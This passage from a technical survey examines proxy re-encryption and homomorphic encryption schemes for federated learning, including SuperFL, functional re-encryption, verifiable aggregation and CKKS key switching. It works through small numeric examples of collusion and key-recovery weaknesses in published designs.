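This procedure applies only to nonzero values. Zero times a random number is still zero, so the access control server would recognise every zero it decrypts. In medical records, a zero often means that a patient does not have a condition or take a drug, so the server could infer from the remaining entries which patients do.

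## Re-encryption schemes that rely on a trusted key authority

The two-server designs are safe only if the servers do not collude. Other designs use one server for both addition and re-encryption, and depend instead on a key authority, an organisation that generates the participants' private keys and distributes them. The authority takes no part in training, but it can usually read anything that participants encrypt.

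### Encrypting to a name

Before using a public key, a sender normally must look it up and check whose it is. Identity-based encryption removes this step because the recipient's name or another public identifier serves as the public key. *ID-Based Multireceiver Homomorphic Proxy Re-Encryption in Federated Learning* (Tseng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) combines identity-based encryption with homomorphic re-encryption. Participants encrypt to public identities, and the cloud server aggregates re-encrypted models for several receivers. Tseng and colleagues report that this makes their scheme outperform its counterparts.

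One way to get these properties, though not necessarily theirs, is to extend an identity-based scheme that Green and Ateniese published in 2007. The authority picks a master secret $s$ and publishes $g^s$. It hashes each identity to a group element $Q$ and gives the owner of that identity the private key $K = Q^s$. To encrypt a number $m$ to the identity, a sender picks a random $r$ and uses a pairing $e$, with $Z = e(g,g)$ as before:

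$$\left(g^r,\; Z^m \cdot e(Q, g^s)^r\right).$$

The owner computes $e(K, g^r)$, which equals the mask $e(Q, g^s)^r$, and divides by it to get $Z^m$.

To delegate, the owner picks a random group element $T$, sends it to each receiver encrypted to that receiver's identity, and gives the proxy the re-encryption key $T/K$. The proxy multiplies the second part of the ciphertext by $e(T/K, g^r)$, which replaces $K$ with $T$ in the mask:

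$$\left(g^r,\; Z^m \cdot e(T, g^r)\right).$$

Every receiver knows $T$, so the proxy needs to convert each ciphertext only once. If all participants use the same $T$, the server can multiply the converted ciphertexts part by part to get an encryption of the total. However, any receiver who colludes with the proxy can divide $T$ by $T/K$ to get a participant's private key.

Whether a scheme avoids this depends on its construction. Tseng and colleagues' scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, meaning that an attacker who picks two messages and sees one of them encrypted cannot tell which it is. Cohen showed that a re-encryption scheme can meet this standard and still expose the delegator's private key to a delegatee. *NTU CNS Final Project Proposal*, a set of student notes, describes the 2022 scheme as relying on a trusted key generation centre and on participants who follow the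 protocol.

Bai, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Using Homomorphic Proxy Re-Encryption to Enhance Security and Privacy*, apply identity-based re-encryption to connected cars. They argue that encryption under a single key cannot resist collusion between a participant and the server, and that multi-key homomorphic encryption does not suit vehicles. Their scheme also needs an authority, because a car's identifier is public and the car cannot derive a private key from it without a secret held by someone else.

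### A server that learns neither the updates nor the total

In functional encryption, a decryption key reveals only the result of one calculation, such as a weighted sum. Earlier federated systems that used functional encryption gave such a key to the server, which therefore saw the global model in every round. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning from Multi-input Functional Proxy Re-encryption* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, presented in 2024) hides the global model from the server as well as the local ones. The scheme assumes that its key generation centre, a trusted third party, never colludes with anyone.

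The keys in their scheme are pairs of numbers, but single numbers show how it works:

1. The centre gives participant $i$ a secret encryption key $s_i$. For agreed weights $y_i$, it also gives every participant the decryption key $d = \sum_i y_i s_i$.
2. Everyone hashes a public label, for instance the round number, to a group element $h$. Participant $i$ encrypts its value $x_i$ as $c_i = h^{s_i} g^{x_i}$.
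3. One participant picks a secret $s'$ and sends the server the re-encryption key $\prod_i h^{s_i(y_i - s')}$.
4. The server raises each $c_i$ to the power $y_i$, multiplies the results and divides by the re-encryption key. With $S = \sum_i s_i$, this leaves
$$g^{\sum_i y_i x_i} \cdot h^{s'S}.$$
5. The participants compute $h^{s'S}$, divide by it and search for the exponent of $g$, which is the weighted sum.

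Take $g = 2$ modulo 23 again, so exponents work modulo 11. Let $h = 8$ and all weights be 1:

| Participant | Key $s_i$ | Value $x_i$ | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The keys add up to 14, so $S = 3$. With $s' = 4$, the re-encryption key is $8^{3 \cdot (1-4)} \equiv 18$. The server multiplies the uploads to get 16, divides by 18 and sends out 6. The participants divide 6 by $8^{4 \cdot 3} \equiv 8$ to get 18, which is $2^6$, so the sum is 6.

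This design resists one kind of collusion better than the schemes with ordinary re-encryption keys. A participant who gives the server $s'$ and $S$ reveals the total, but the server cannot substitute a single upload for the total, because the masks cancel only when all the uploads are present.

The same property can expose a participant's secret key when that participant drops out. Suppose participant 3 leaves and the centre issues a decryption key for the weights (1, 1, 0), which is $2 + 5 = 7$. The others already hold the key for (1, 1, 1), which is 3. Subtracting gives $3 - 7 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$, participant 3's secret key. Anyone who has this key and participant 3's old upload, 4, can divide the upload by $8^7 \equiv 12$ to get $8 = 2^3$ and read the value 3. Feng and colleagues set out to stop the server from combining keys and ciphertexts from different rounds, and the server never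 receives $d$. But the participants do, so the server can recover the value if one of them colludes with it.

Unequal weights can have the same effect without a dropout. The participants then need $S$ as well as $d$, and $S$ is the key for a second set of weights. In a federation of three, a participant who knows its own key, $d$ and $S$ has two equations for the two remaining keys, and can solve them unless the other two participants have equal weights. The centre could prevent both attacks by issuing new encryption keys whenever the weights change, but it would then have to stay involved throughout training.

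If a participant encrypts two model weights with the same key and label, dividing one ciphertext by the other reveals the difference between the weights, as with the repeated masks in the 2019 system. Feng and colleagues' published algorithms use one index for both participants and vector entries, so it is unclear whether each entry has its own key.

The framework was tested with a small image network on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. It was compared with five alternatives, including CKKS, differential privacy and an earlier functional-encryption system. It reportedly had lower communication overhead and higher computational efficiency, with no loss of accuracy. The charts cover times of up to 1,000 seconds for 100 training rounds and up to 8 milliseconds for aggregation with 2 to 20 participants.

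A third chart shows the individual algorithms taking at most 500 microseconds on vectors of up to 1,000 values, which would be half a microsecond per value. Encrypting one value takes several exponentiations, each typically taking tens of microseconds in a group of secure size, so either the unit is wrong or the test probably left out much of the work. The participants must also search for each sum separately, as in Derler and colleagues' additive pairing scheme.

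### Re-encrypting the key instead of the updates

A federation can re-encrypt only the key that decrypts the model weights, rather than thousands of encrypted weights. *Conditional Proxy Re-Encryption-Based Key Sharing Mechanism for Clustered Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for clustered federated learning, in which participants with similar data form groups and each group trains its own model. Participants encrypt their updates with ordinary homomorphic encryption. The scheme encrypts the homomorphic keys and stores them in the cloud, and a proxy re-encrypts them for other members of the group.

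The re-encryption is conditional. The sender attaches a set of conditions to the ciphertext, and the re-encryption key contains a tree of requirements. Each leaf names a condition, and each inner node requires a certain number of its branches to be satisfied. The proxy can convert the ciphertext only if the attached conditions satisfy the tree. For example, a group might require both the right cluster and the current month.

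The scheme can aim for a stronger security standard than Tseng and colleagues' scheme because nobody needs to add encrypted keys. Zhang and colleagues give a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker may also ask for decryptions of other ciphertexts. Additively homomorphic encryption cannot fully meet this standard, because an attacker could add 1 to the encrypted value, ask for the decryption of the result and subtract 1.

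Converting one key took 53 milliseconds, compared with 170 milliseconds for an earlier scheme, and creating the re-encryption key took 28 milliseconds. These times don't grow with the model's size. A separate integrity check detects whether the cloud has altered the stored keys, but it requires another trusted party to challenge the cloud. Its setup took 18.9 seconds instead of 9,480. The figure 53.06 appears both as the conversion time in milliseconds and as the integrity check's proof time in seconds, so one of the two may be a copying error.

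Re-encryption controls who receives the homomorphic private key, but every member of a group ends up with the same one, so each group still has the collusion problem of Phong and colleagues' system.

*PPFL-RDSN* (2025), a system for reconstructing images, suggests a similar use of re-encryption. It encrypts each image under a fresh key, and an untrusted proxy could convert that key for participants who gain access later. This option would help participants share content, but it does not sum model updates.

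### Checking that the aggregator added correctly

Encryption does not ensure that the aggregator returns the right total. The aggregator could leave out an update, count one twice or add something of its own. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *SealAgg* that secure aggregation keeps updates confidential but does not stop a malicious server from tampering with the result.

Homomorphic proxy re-authentication applies the idea of re-encryption to signatures. In the version by Derler and colleagues, participant $i$ has a private number $\beta_i$ and publishes $g^{\beta_i}$ and $g^{1/\beta_i}$. It signs its value $m_i$ as

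$$\sigma_i = (H_i \cdot u^{m_i})^{\beta_i},$$

where $u$ is a public group element and $H_i$ is a hash of the round's tag and the participant's identity. The receiver has its own secret $\alpha$. It raises $g^{1/\beta_i}$ to the power $\alpha$ and gives the result, $g^{\alpha/\beta_i}$, to the aggregator as a conversion key. Pairing the signature with this key cancels $\beta_i$:

$$e(\sigma_i,\, g^{\alpha/\beta_i}) = e(H_i \cdot u^{m_i},\, g)^{\alpha}.$$

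Multiplying these values for all participants gives

$$e\Big(\prod_i H_i \cdot u^{\sum_i m_i},\; g\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

The receiver decrypts the total, computes this expression from it and compares. If the aggregator has changed the total, the two values differ. The receiver doesn't need to see any individual update.

Anyone can verify an ordinary signature with the public key, so the aggregator could use one to test guesses for $m_i$. To prevent this, Derler and colleagues multiply each signature by a random factor and encrypt the random exponent alongside the update. After the aggregator adds and converts the ciphertexts, the receiver can obtain the combined factor and remove it.

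Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable federated aggregation method based on homomorphic proxy re-authentication*, applied the technique to federated learning. Participants verify the total, and the aggregator verifies who sent each update and whether anyone altered it in transit. They hide the updates with double masks instead of homomorphic encryption. They report that the method resists forged messages and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, and that verification still works when participants drop out.

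The check fails if a participant colludes with the aggregator. The participant can raise the aggregator's conversion key $g^{\alpha/\beta_i}$ to the power $\beta_i$ to get $g^\alpha$, which lets the two compute a valid authenticator for any total. Derler and colleagues acknowledge that no such scheme can protect against dishonest signers and a dishonest aggregator at the same time. The check therefore fails under the same collusion that leads federations to give up a shared private key.

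An aggregator can also leave out some participants' updates and claim that those participants dropped out. The receiver checks the total against the list of contributors, so a total that matches the shortened list passes. If the list names only one participant, the total is that participant's update. Receivers should refuse lists below a minimum length and, where possible, ask the missing participants whether they dropped out. A participant can still sign a harmful update, because the check proves only that the aggregator added what participants signed.

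Other designs verify the sum without re-authentication. *PriVeriFL* (2024) checks a Paillier-encrypted total with a homomorphic hash, in which the product of the participants' hashes equals the hash of their sum. These protocols are easy to get wrong. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) repaired a security flaw in a verification protocol that Guo had previously published with coauthors.

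### What a compromised authority exposes

The authority does not normally receive the uploads, but the aggregator does. If the two collude, or if someone steals the authority's secrets and intercepts the traffic, encryption no longer protects the updates:

| Design | What the authority holds | What it can read with the uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based (Tseng and colleagues, Bai and colleagues) | The master secret behind every private key | Every update encrypted to an identity |
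| Functional (Feng and colleagues) | Every participant's encryption key | Every update and every total |
| Conditional (Zhang and colleagues) | The master secret behind the users' private keys | The stored homomorphic keys, and through them every update |

The authority can do this without sending a message that participants might notice. Replacing the master secret after a theft protects only future updates. A single compromise can therefore expose more than a dishonest member of one of Zhang and colleagues' clusters could.

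Erasing the secrets after setup would help, but the authority often needs them later. An identity-based authority needs the master secret whenever someone joins, and Feng and colleagues' centre needs the encryption keys whenever the weights change. A fixed consortium of hospitals could enrol everyone on one day and then destroy the secret in front of witnesses, but a fleet of cars could not, because it keeps gaining members. Another solution is to divide the secret among several organisations using threshold cryptography.

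Many newer designs still carry this risk. In *Federated Learning* (2025), an independent authority generates and distributes all the keys. The design uses hybrid homomorphic encryption, in which participants encrypt their updates with a fast conventional cipher and the server converts the result into a homomorphic ciphertext without seeing the updates. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) criticises earlier designs of this type because all participants share one homomorphic key pair. One of its remedies is to encrypt each participant's encrypted cipher key again under the server's RSA key, so that other participants cannot open it. This stops a malicious participant who acts alone, but a colluding server could remove the RSA layer and pass the encrypted cipher key on.

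### Re-encryption with keys that participants make themselves

Re-encryption does not require an authority. In Derler and colleagues' construction, each participant generates its own keys and needs only the receiver's public key to create a re-encryption key. In Rabaninejad and colleagues' design, each user also creates its own re-encryption key, sends it to the proxy once over a secure channel, and then sends only one message per round.

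Participants still need to know that a public key is genuine. An organisation that certifies public keys can confirm this without ever holding a private key. A dishonest certifier can issue a false certificate and trick participants into encrypting for the wrong party, but it cannot decrypt updates they have already sent under genuine keys. Participants can also compare certificates with each other, so this fraud is easier to detect than silent decryption by a key authority.

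Schemes without a key authority still require trust, however. Rabaninejad and colleagues' design needs a proxy and an aggregator that do not collude, as well as at least three contributing users in each round, at least two of them honest. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning against Malicious Clients Based on Verifiable Functional Encryption* (2025) avoids both a trusted third party and a pair of non-colluding servers, but it uses decentralised functional encryption instead of re-encryption.

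## Re-encryption between two servers that also filter poisoned updates

An aggregator that cannot read the updates cannot notice a harmful one. A participant can poison the global model by training on wrong labels or by sending invented numbers. Suppose 18 of 20 participants send roughly the same update $u$, and the other two send $-10u$. The total is then about $18u - 20u = -2u$, and the model gets worse.

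The usual defences against poisoning compare individual updates. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its neighbours, the median ignores extreme values, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) note in *PRoVEFL* that hiding updates from the server makes malicious ones harder to identify, and that comparisons under encryption still require a lot of computation.

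In *SuperFL* (Zhao, Zhou and Wan, 2024), a shuffle server averages encrypted updates in small random groups and re-encrypts the averages. An analysis server then decrypts the averages and discards suspicious groups. The scheme needs a trusted key authority, and the two servers must not collude. It replaces Paillier encryption with CKKS, which encrypts much faster.

### Encrypting approximate numbers

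Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced CKKS in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, presented in 2017. The private key $s$ is a polynomial with small coefficients. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, $c_0$ and $c_1$, that satisfy

$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + e \pmod q,$$

where $m$ is the message, $\Delta$ is an agreed scale and $e$ is a small random error. Without the error, anyone who knew the message could solve this equation for $s$. With it, finding $s$ is an instance of learning with errors.

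Exact lattice schemes keep the message and the error apart, so decryption can round the error away. CKKS leaves the error in and treats it like the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The key holder computes $c_0 + c_1 s$, divides by $\Delta$ and gets $m + e/\Delta$. Model weights are already approximate, so a small error does little harm.

In practice the polynomials have thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext holds up to half as many numbers. CKKS can also multiply ciphertexts, which multiplies their scales, so a step called rescaling divides the result back down. SuperFL needs only addition and division by the group size.

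A small example can use single numbers instead of polynomials. Take $q = 10{,}000$, so that only the last four digits count, with $\Delta = 100$ and $s = 37$:

| Message | Error | $c_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_0 + 37c_1$ | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2 | 1945 | 4821 | 322 | 3.22 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 9827 | 7306 | 149 | 1.49 |
| Sum of both | 1 | 1772 | 2127 | 471 | 4.71 |

The aggregator gets the last row by adding the two ciphertexts part by part. The correct sum is 4.70.

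### Re-encryption by key switching

Suppose a proxy has to convert the sum, $(1772, 2127)$, for a delegatee whose private key is $t = 52$. Only the term $c_1 s$ involves the old key. The proxy doesn't know $s$, but if it has an encryption of $s$ under the new key, it can multiply that by $c_1$ to get an encryption of $c_1 s$.

Doing this directly would also multiply the error in the encrypted key by 2127 and drown the message. The re-encryption key therefore contains separate encryptions of $s$, $10s$, $100s$ and $1000s$, and the proxy multiplies each by one digit of $c_1$:

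| Encrypted value | First part | Second part | What $t$ decrypts | Digit of 2127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 37$ | 6706 | 3141 | 38 | 7 |
| $10s = 370$ | 2216 | 5926 | 368 | 2 |
| $100s = 3700$ | 5085 | 5358 | 3701 | 1 |
| $1000s \equiv 7000$ | 7763 | 9793 | 6999 | 2 |

The proxy multiplies each row by its digit, adds the rows, and adds the old $c_0$ to the first part of the sum, which gives $(3757, 8783)$. The delegatee computes $3757 + 52 \cdot 8783 \equiv 473$ and decodes this as 4.73.

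Conversion has raised the error from 1 to 3. It adds $\sum_j d_j e_j$, where $d_j$ are the digits of $c_1$ and $e_j$ are the errors in the rows. Here the sum is $7 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 1 = 2$. Each further conversion adds more error, so the designers have to choose parameters that allow for it.

Key switching works in one direction. The delegator needs only the delegatee's public key to create the re-encryption key, so the delegator learns nothing about $t$. But if the proxy and the delegatee collude, they can recover the delegator's private key, as in the 1998 scheme. They decrypt the third row to get 3701, divide by 100 and round to 37.

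### A round of SuperFL

The key authority generates two key pairs. All participants receive the first public key, and nobody but the authority has the private key that matches it. The analysis server receives the second private key, and the shuffle server receives a re-encryption key from the first pair to the second. (The printed formula for this key has the two pairs the wrong way round and would convert in the opposite direction, which is presumably a slip.) Each round then has four steps:

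1. Every participant trains the model on its own data, compresses the update, encrypts it and sends it to the shuffle server.
2. The shuffle server divides the uploads into random groups, averages each group under encryption and converts the averages to the analysis server's key.
3. The analysis server decrypts the averages and compares them with an update that it computes from its own small, trusted dataset.
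4. It averages the groups that pass and sends the result, unencrypted, to all participants.

Re-encryption adds less protection here than in the earlier designs. If participants encrypted directly under the analysis server's key, the shuffle server still couldn't read anything, but the analysis server could decrypt any upload it intercepted on the way to the shuffle server. Re-encryption prevents this, but so would an ordinary secure channel.

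Compression has to be linear, because the shuffle server adds compressed updates. SuperFL adds each value, with a random sign, into a few slots of a much shorter list. Suppose the values 5 and 1 share one slot with the signs + and −, and no others use it. The slot holds $5 - 1 = 4$, and decompression returns 4 and −4. These are poor estimates, but the errors cancel on average over all random choices of slots and signs. However, SuperFL chooses the slots and signs only once and reuses them in every round. This limits the directions in which the model can change, although the experiments suggest that moderate compression leaves enough of them.

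The analysis server applies two filters. The first compares the length (norm) of each group's average with that of the trusted update. The server multiplies the smallest difference by a constant greater than 1 and rejects every group whose difference is at or above that limit. The second filter uses the first principal component, the direction along which the averages and the trusted update vary most. The server applies a similar limit to each group's distance from the trusted update along that direction, but the limit is looser for groups on the same side of zero as the trusted update. If no group passes both filters, the model stays the same for that round.

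Because each limit depends on the best-matching group, one very good match can exclude honest groups. If the differences in length are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the constant is 2, the limit is 0.2 and only one group passes.

### How well the filter works

Zhao and colleagues simulated 20 participants in five groups over 40 rounds. They trained a network with about 62,000 weights on MNIST, the handwritten digits, and one with about 640,000 on CIFAR-10, the small photographs. Between one and four participants attacked by shifting every label to the next class, by adding random noise to their models, or by reversing their updates and multiplying them by ten. The comparison methods, Krum and the median, also worked on group averages. These are the error rates with four attackers and data spread unevenly among participants:

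| Data and attack | SuperFL | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wrong labels | 3% | 13% | 7% |
| MNIST, random noise | 3% | 2% | 24% |
| MNIST, reversed updates | 3% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 37% | 39% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed updates | 36% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. Krum and the median fail because they need most of their inputs to be clean, and a few attackers can spoil most of the groups. SuperFL relies on the trusted dataset and needs only one clean group. However, Krum did slightly better than SuperFL against random noise on MNIST.

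SuperFL's headline result is an accuracy loss of at most 2% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10 at compression ratios of 5 to 40. The CIFAR-10 figure holds only when the data is spread evenly, where the error rate rises from 27% under ordinary averaging without attackers to at most 33%. With uneven data, it rises from 29% to 37%. Attackers don't account for all of the loss, because SuperFL's error rate was already 34% without them.

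These figures are for 40-fold compression on MNIST and 5-fold on CIFAR-10. With four participants shifting labels, the MNIST error rose from 3.6% at 40-fold compression to 5.6% at 80-fold and 25% at 160-fold. The experiments timed compression but not encryption or conversion, so they don't show how much time re-encryption adds.

The filter also discards honest updates. With four attackers placed at random, a group of four has a 38% chance of containing none of them. A perfect filter would therefore keep fewer than two groups on average and discard the updates of more than half of the 16 honest participants. It would also be useful to know how SuperFL handles subtler attacks than the three tested, such as harmful updates of normal length from attackers who understand the filter, or a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses.

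### A group in which all but one collude

The conclusion of the security proof is that the servers and malicious participants "can get nothing about the sensitive information of honest clients", explicitly including when the analysis server colludes with participants. This is false for a group of four in which three members collude.

Suppose the analysis server decrypts an average of 2.5 for one value, and the three colluders sent 1, 2 and 4. Then the fourth participant sent $4 \cdot 2.5 - 7 = 3$. The same subtraction works for every value in the compressed update.

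The shuffle server doesn't reveal who is in which group, but the colluders can signal their group by each putting 1,000 in an agreed slot, where honest values are tiny. If all three are in one group, its average in that slot is about 750. The filter will probably reject this group, but only after the analysis server has read the average.

With three colluders among 20 participants, this happens in one round out of 57, so the chance of it happening at least once in 40 rounds is about 51%. With four colluders, the largest number of attackers in the experiments, some group contains exactly three of them in 6.6% of rounds, which raises the 40-round chance to more than 93%. The colluders can't choose their victim and may not know who it is. They also get only the compressed update, in which several gradient values share a slot, so dividing one gradient by another no longer recovers an input. But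 they know how the compression works and can search for training data whose compressed gradient matches.

The proof replaces the group averages with random vectors and wrongly claims that the analysis server can't tell the difference. The server can, because the colluders' signal appears only in the real averages. Zhao and colleagues consider the case of a single honest participant only for the final average over all accepted groups, and call it unrealistic with enough participants. But the attack requires only one group with a single honest participant.

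Larger groups would protect better against collusion, but they weaken the filter. To guarantee one clean group, there must be fewer attackers than groups. With 1,000 participants in groups of 50, it is very unlikely that 49 of 200 colluders would be in the same group. However, 20 attackers, or 2% of the participants, could spoil every group. With groups of four, the filter can tolerate almost 25%.

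The paper acknowledges that drawing new groups each round creates another leak. Suppose four participants' updates barely change near the end of training and stay at 3, 5, 9 and 4. If the first participant is paired with each of the others in turn, the analysis server sees the pair sums 8, 12 and 7, along with a total of 21. It can compute $(8 + 12 + 7 - 21)/2 = 3$, the first participant's update. Real updates change between rounds, and the analysis server would have to work out the groupings, so collusion within a group is the more serious threat.

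The participants must also trust the shuffle server to draw the groups honestly. Zhao, Wan and Guan (2024) later warned of adversarial manipulation in aggregation designs that resemble grouping. In SuperFL, a dishonest shuffle server could submit one participant's upload as a group average and submit nonsense for the other groups. Only that upload would pass the filter, and the analysis server would publish it. The scheme rules this out only by assuming that the shuffle server follows the protocol.

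### Publishing a decrypted average

Even if no group leaks, the published average can expose the analysis server's private key. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that a CKKS ciphertext and its decrypted value can together reveal the key, because the decrypted value contains the error meant to protect the key.

In the small example, an attacker has the ciphertext $(1945, 4821)$ and sees the decrypted value, 3.22. It can write

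$$4821 \cdot s \equiv 322 - 1945 \equiv 8377 \pmod{10{,}000},$$

and the only solution is $s = 37$. An exact scheme would have returned 3.2, leaving the attacker with an unknown error and an equation it can't solve at realistic sizes.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, using calculations that included a simple mean, and recovered keys within seconds. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, but the standard definition of security assumes that the attacker sees no decrypted results. That omission makes no difference for exact schemes but matters a great deal for approximate ones such as CKKS. In one of their examples, a group of hospitals encrypts records for a cloud service, and the answer to a single permitted query may be enough to expose the whole database.

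SuperFL fits this pattern. The shuffle server holds the converted group averages as ciphertexts, and the security proof assumes that it also sees the final average. It doesn't know which of the five groups passed the filter, but there are only 31 possibilities. An honest-but-curious server can try each one by adding the corresponding ciphertexts and solving for the analysis server's key. It can recognize the correct solution by its small coefficients. With that key, the shuffle server can decrypt its own re-encryption key, obtain the participants' common private key and read every upload.

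The attack works only if the analysis server publishes its results at high precision without adding noise. Zhao and colleagues don't describe adding noise, but they used the OpenFHE library, so whether noise is added may depend on the library's settings. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* warns about almost the same situation, in which data owners encrypt under a common public key and receive the resulting model. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responded to the attack by examining which applications it affects. A key holder who never shares decrypted results is safe from it, but a federation has to share its model.

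The remedy, called noise flooding, is to add enough random noise to hide the error before releasing a result. According to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024), follow-up work in 2022 proved that this makes CKKS secure in this setting. However, Nabokov (2024), in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, recovered keys when the amount of noise was based on the average size of the error instead of the largest possible size. Exact schemes aren't automatically safe either. *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE* describes a related attack that exploits occasional decryption failures in their implementations.

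### Seeing a ciphertext before and after conversion

Key switching creates a similar risk for the delegator's old private key. The delegatee may be able to recover it from honestly converted ciphertexts, without seeing the re-encryption key. Cohen's stricter definition is meant to exclude this risk.

In the example, the original ciphertext was $(1772, 2127)$ and the converted one decrypted to 473. Let $u_0, \dots, u_3$ be the four values that $t$ decrypts from the re-encryption key, which the delegatee doesn't know. The proxy multiplied them by the digits of 2127, so

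$$7u_0 + 2u_1 + u_2 + 2u_3 \equiv 473 - 1772 \equiv 8701 \pmod{10{,}000}.$$

The delegatee knows everything here except the four $u_j$. Each additional ciphertext it sees both before and after conversion gives another equation with the same unknowns, so four suitable ciphertexts are enough to solve for all four. It then has $u_2 = 3701$ and rounds $37.01$ to get the old private key.

In SuperFL, the delegatee is the analysis server. If it intercepted the uploads and worked out which four belong to each group, it could add up each group itself and then read every upload it had intercepted. Re-encryption was supposed to prevent this, so the scheme still needs a secure channel unless the conversion is made safe.

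In 2025, Cohen, Cousins and colleagues, in *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security*, made it safe with more noise. Before switching keys, the proxy adds a fresh encryption of zero and a large random error. After switching, it scales the ciphertext down, which shrinks the error again. If key switching adds an error of at most $b$, the large random error needs a standard deviation of

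$$\sigma = b\sqrt{12\tau}\; 2^{\nu/2},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of conversions the attacker may see and $\nu$ is the desired statistical security in bits. They used $\nu = 48$ in their tests.

The fresh encryption of zero is not enough on its own. A 2019 scheme relied on it and was claimed to meet the stricter definition, but its noise is small. An attacker can have the same ciphertext converted many times and average the results, which cancels the fresh noise and leaves the original error. Cohen and colleagues outline this attack but did not run it. The much larger noise they use prevents averaging for up to $\tau$ conversions, after which the parties need new keys.

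For short messages converted once, the protection raised the time per conversion from 0.19 to 2.04 milliseconds and the ciphertext size from 17 to 65 kilobytes. The overhead grows steeply if several proxies convert a ciphertext one after another. To allow 13 conversions, the ciphertext has to start at 6.5 megabytes. SuperFL needs only one conversion, so the delay would hardly matter next to the training time.

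The tests used an exact scheme, which rounds the added noise away. Cohen and colleagues say the method extends to CKKS, but in CKKS the noise stays in the message. If each of SuperFL's group averages fits in one ciphertext, 40 rounds with five groups require 200 conversions. With $\nu = 48$, the formula gives noise about 800 million times as large as the key-switching error. To keep the same precision, the scale $\Delta$ would have to grow by about 30 bits, which requires a larger modulus and possibly longer polynomials.

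This noise doesn't prevent the attack on published averages, because the shuffle server adds the noise before forming the final ciphertext and can still write the same equation for the analysis server's key. To prevent the attack, the analysis server has to add its own noise before publishing anything.

### Filtering individual updates

More recent designs try to avoid the compromise between privacy and filtering. *AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024) criticises earlier defences based on Paillier and CKKS for being slow, supporting only one filtering rule and showing the final model to the server. SuperFL's analysis server also sees the model, which it needs to compute the trusted update. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) combines homomorphic encryption with random projections that roughly preserve the distances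 between updates, so a filter can work on much shorter vectors.

Kasyap and colleagues use several servers without re-encryption. Each server holds a share of the private key, and decryption needs every share. Participants multiply their encrypted updates by a secret random number $r$, which is the same for everyone in a round. The servers compute distances or differences under encryption, then decrypt the results together. Multiplying everything by $r$ doesn't change which distance is larger, so the servers can apply Krum, a trimmed mean or FLTrust to the decrypted values. The filter checks each participant separately, so one attacker no longer spoils the updates of three others.

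When up to 40% of participants attacked, including with backdoors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed close to the 90% reached without attackers. When the filter was a simple limit on update size, each server took 3.5 seconds for 200 participants and 500,000 weights, compared with 31 seconds for ELSA, an earlier two-server system. More complex rules required more resources. With 200 participants and only 100,000 weights, Krum required 26 gigabytes of communication because it compares every pair of updates, while FLTrust required about half a gigabyte.

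The privacy of this design is much weaker than its proofs suggest. For FLTrust, the servers multiply each value of an update by the matching value of the trusted update and decrypt all the products. They know the trusted update, so they can divide it out and obtain the participant's entire update multiplied by $r$. According to the proof, each value looks random because $r$ is random, but all the values share the same $r$. In the single-neuron example, $r = 7$ turns the gradients −1.2, −2.0 and −0.4 into −8.4, −14 and −2.8, and dividing the first two by the third gives the inputs, 3 and 5. Kasyap and colleagues add a second mask to stop a participant and a server from working out $r$ together, but they keep it small enough to preserve the order of the values, so the ratios remain approximately right.

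Outsiders can recover an update even more easily, because every participant publishes $g^u$ for each value $u$ in its update so that the servers can check each other's work. The base $g$ is also public, and a model weight rounded to 32 bits has only about four billion possible values, so standard methods can compute $u$ from $g^u$ in roughly 65,000 steps.

Both problems look fixable. The servers could add up the FLTrust products under encryption and decrypt only the total, which would reveal one number per participant instead of a whole update. Participants could also include a fresh random factor in each published value, as Derler and colleagues do with their signatures, although the checks between servers would then have to change.

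## Sharing the re-encryption key, or doing without one

A proxy that holds a whole re-encryption key may be able to expose a participant's private key with only the receiver's help. In *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Threshold Re-Encryption*, Nakashima, Sugizaki and colleagues therefore divide the re-encryption key among several proxies, all of which would have to collude with the receiver to expose the private key. As in an earlier scheme, whose single proxy held the whole re-encryption key, participants encrypt under their own keys and the proxies convert only the total.

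Participants can also avoid a shared private key without re-encryption, either by decrypting the total together or by hiding their updates with random numbers that cancel in the sum.

### Adding updates under different keys

In multi-key homomorphic encryption, the aggregator can add ciphertexts encrypted under different keys. Nakashima and colleagues use a multi-key version of BFV, an exact lattice scheme. As in CKKS, a ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ under the private key $s$ satisfies $c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + e$, but BFV decryption rounds away the error $e$.

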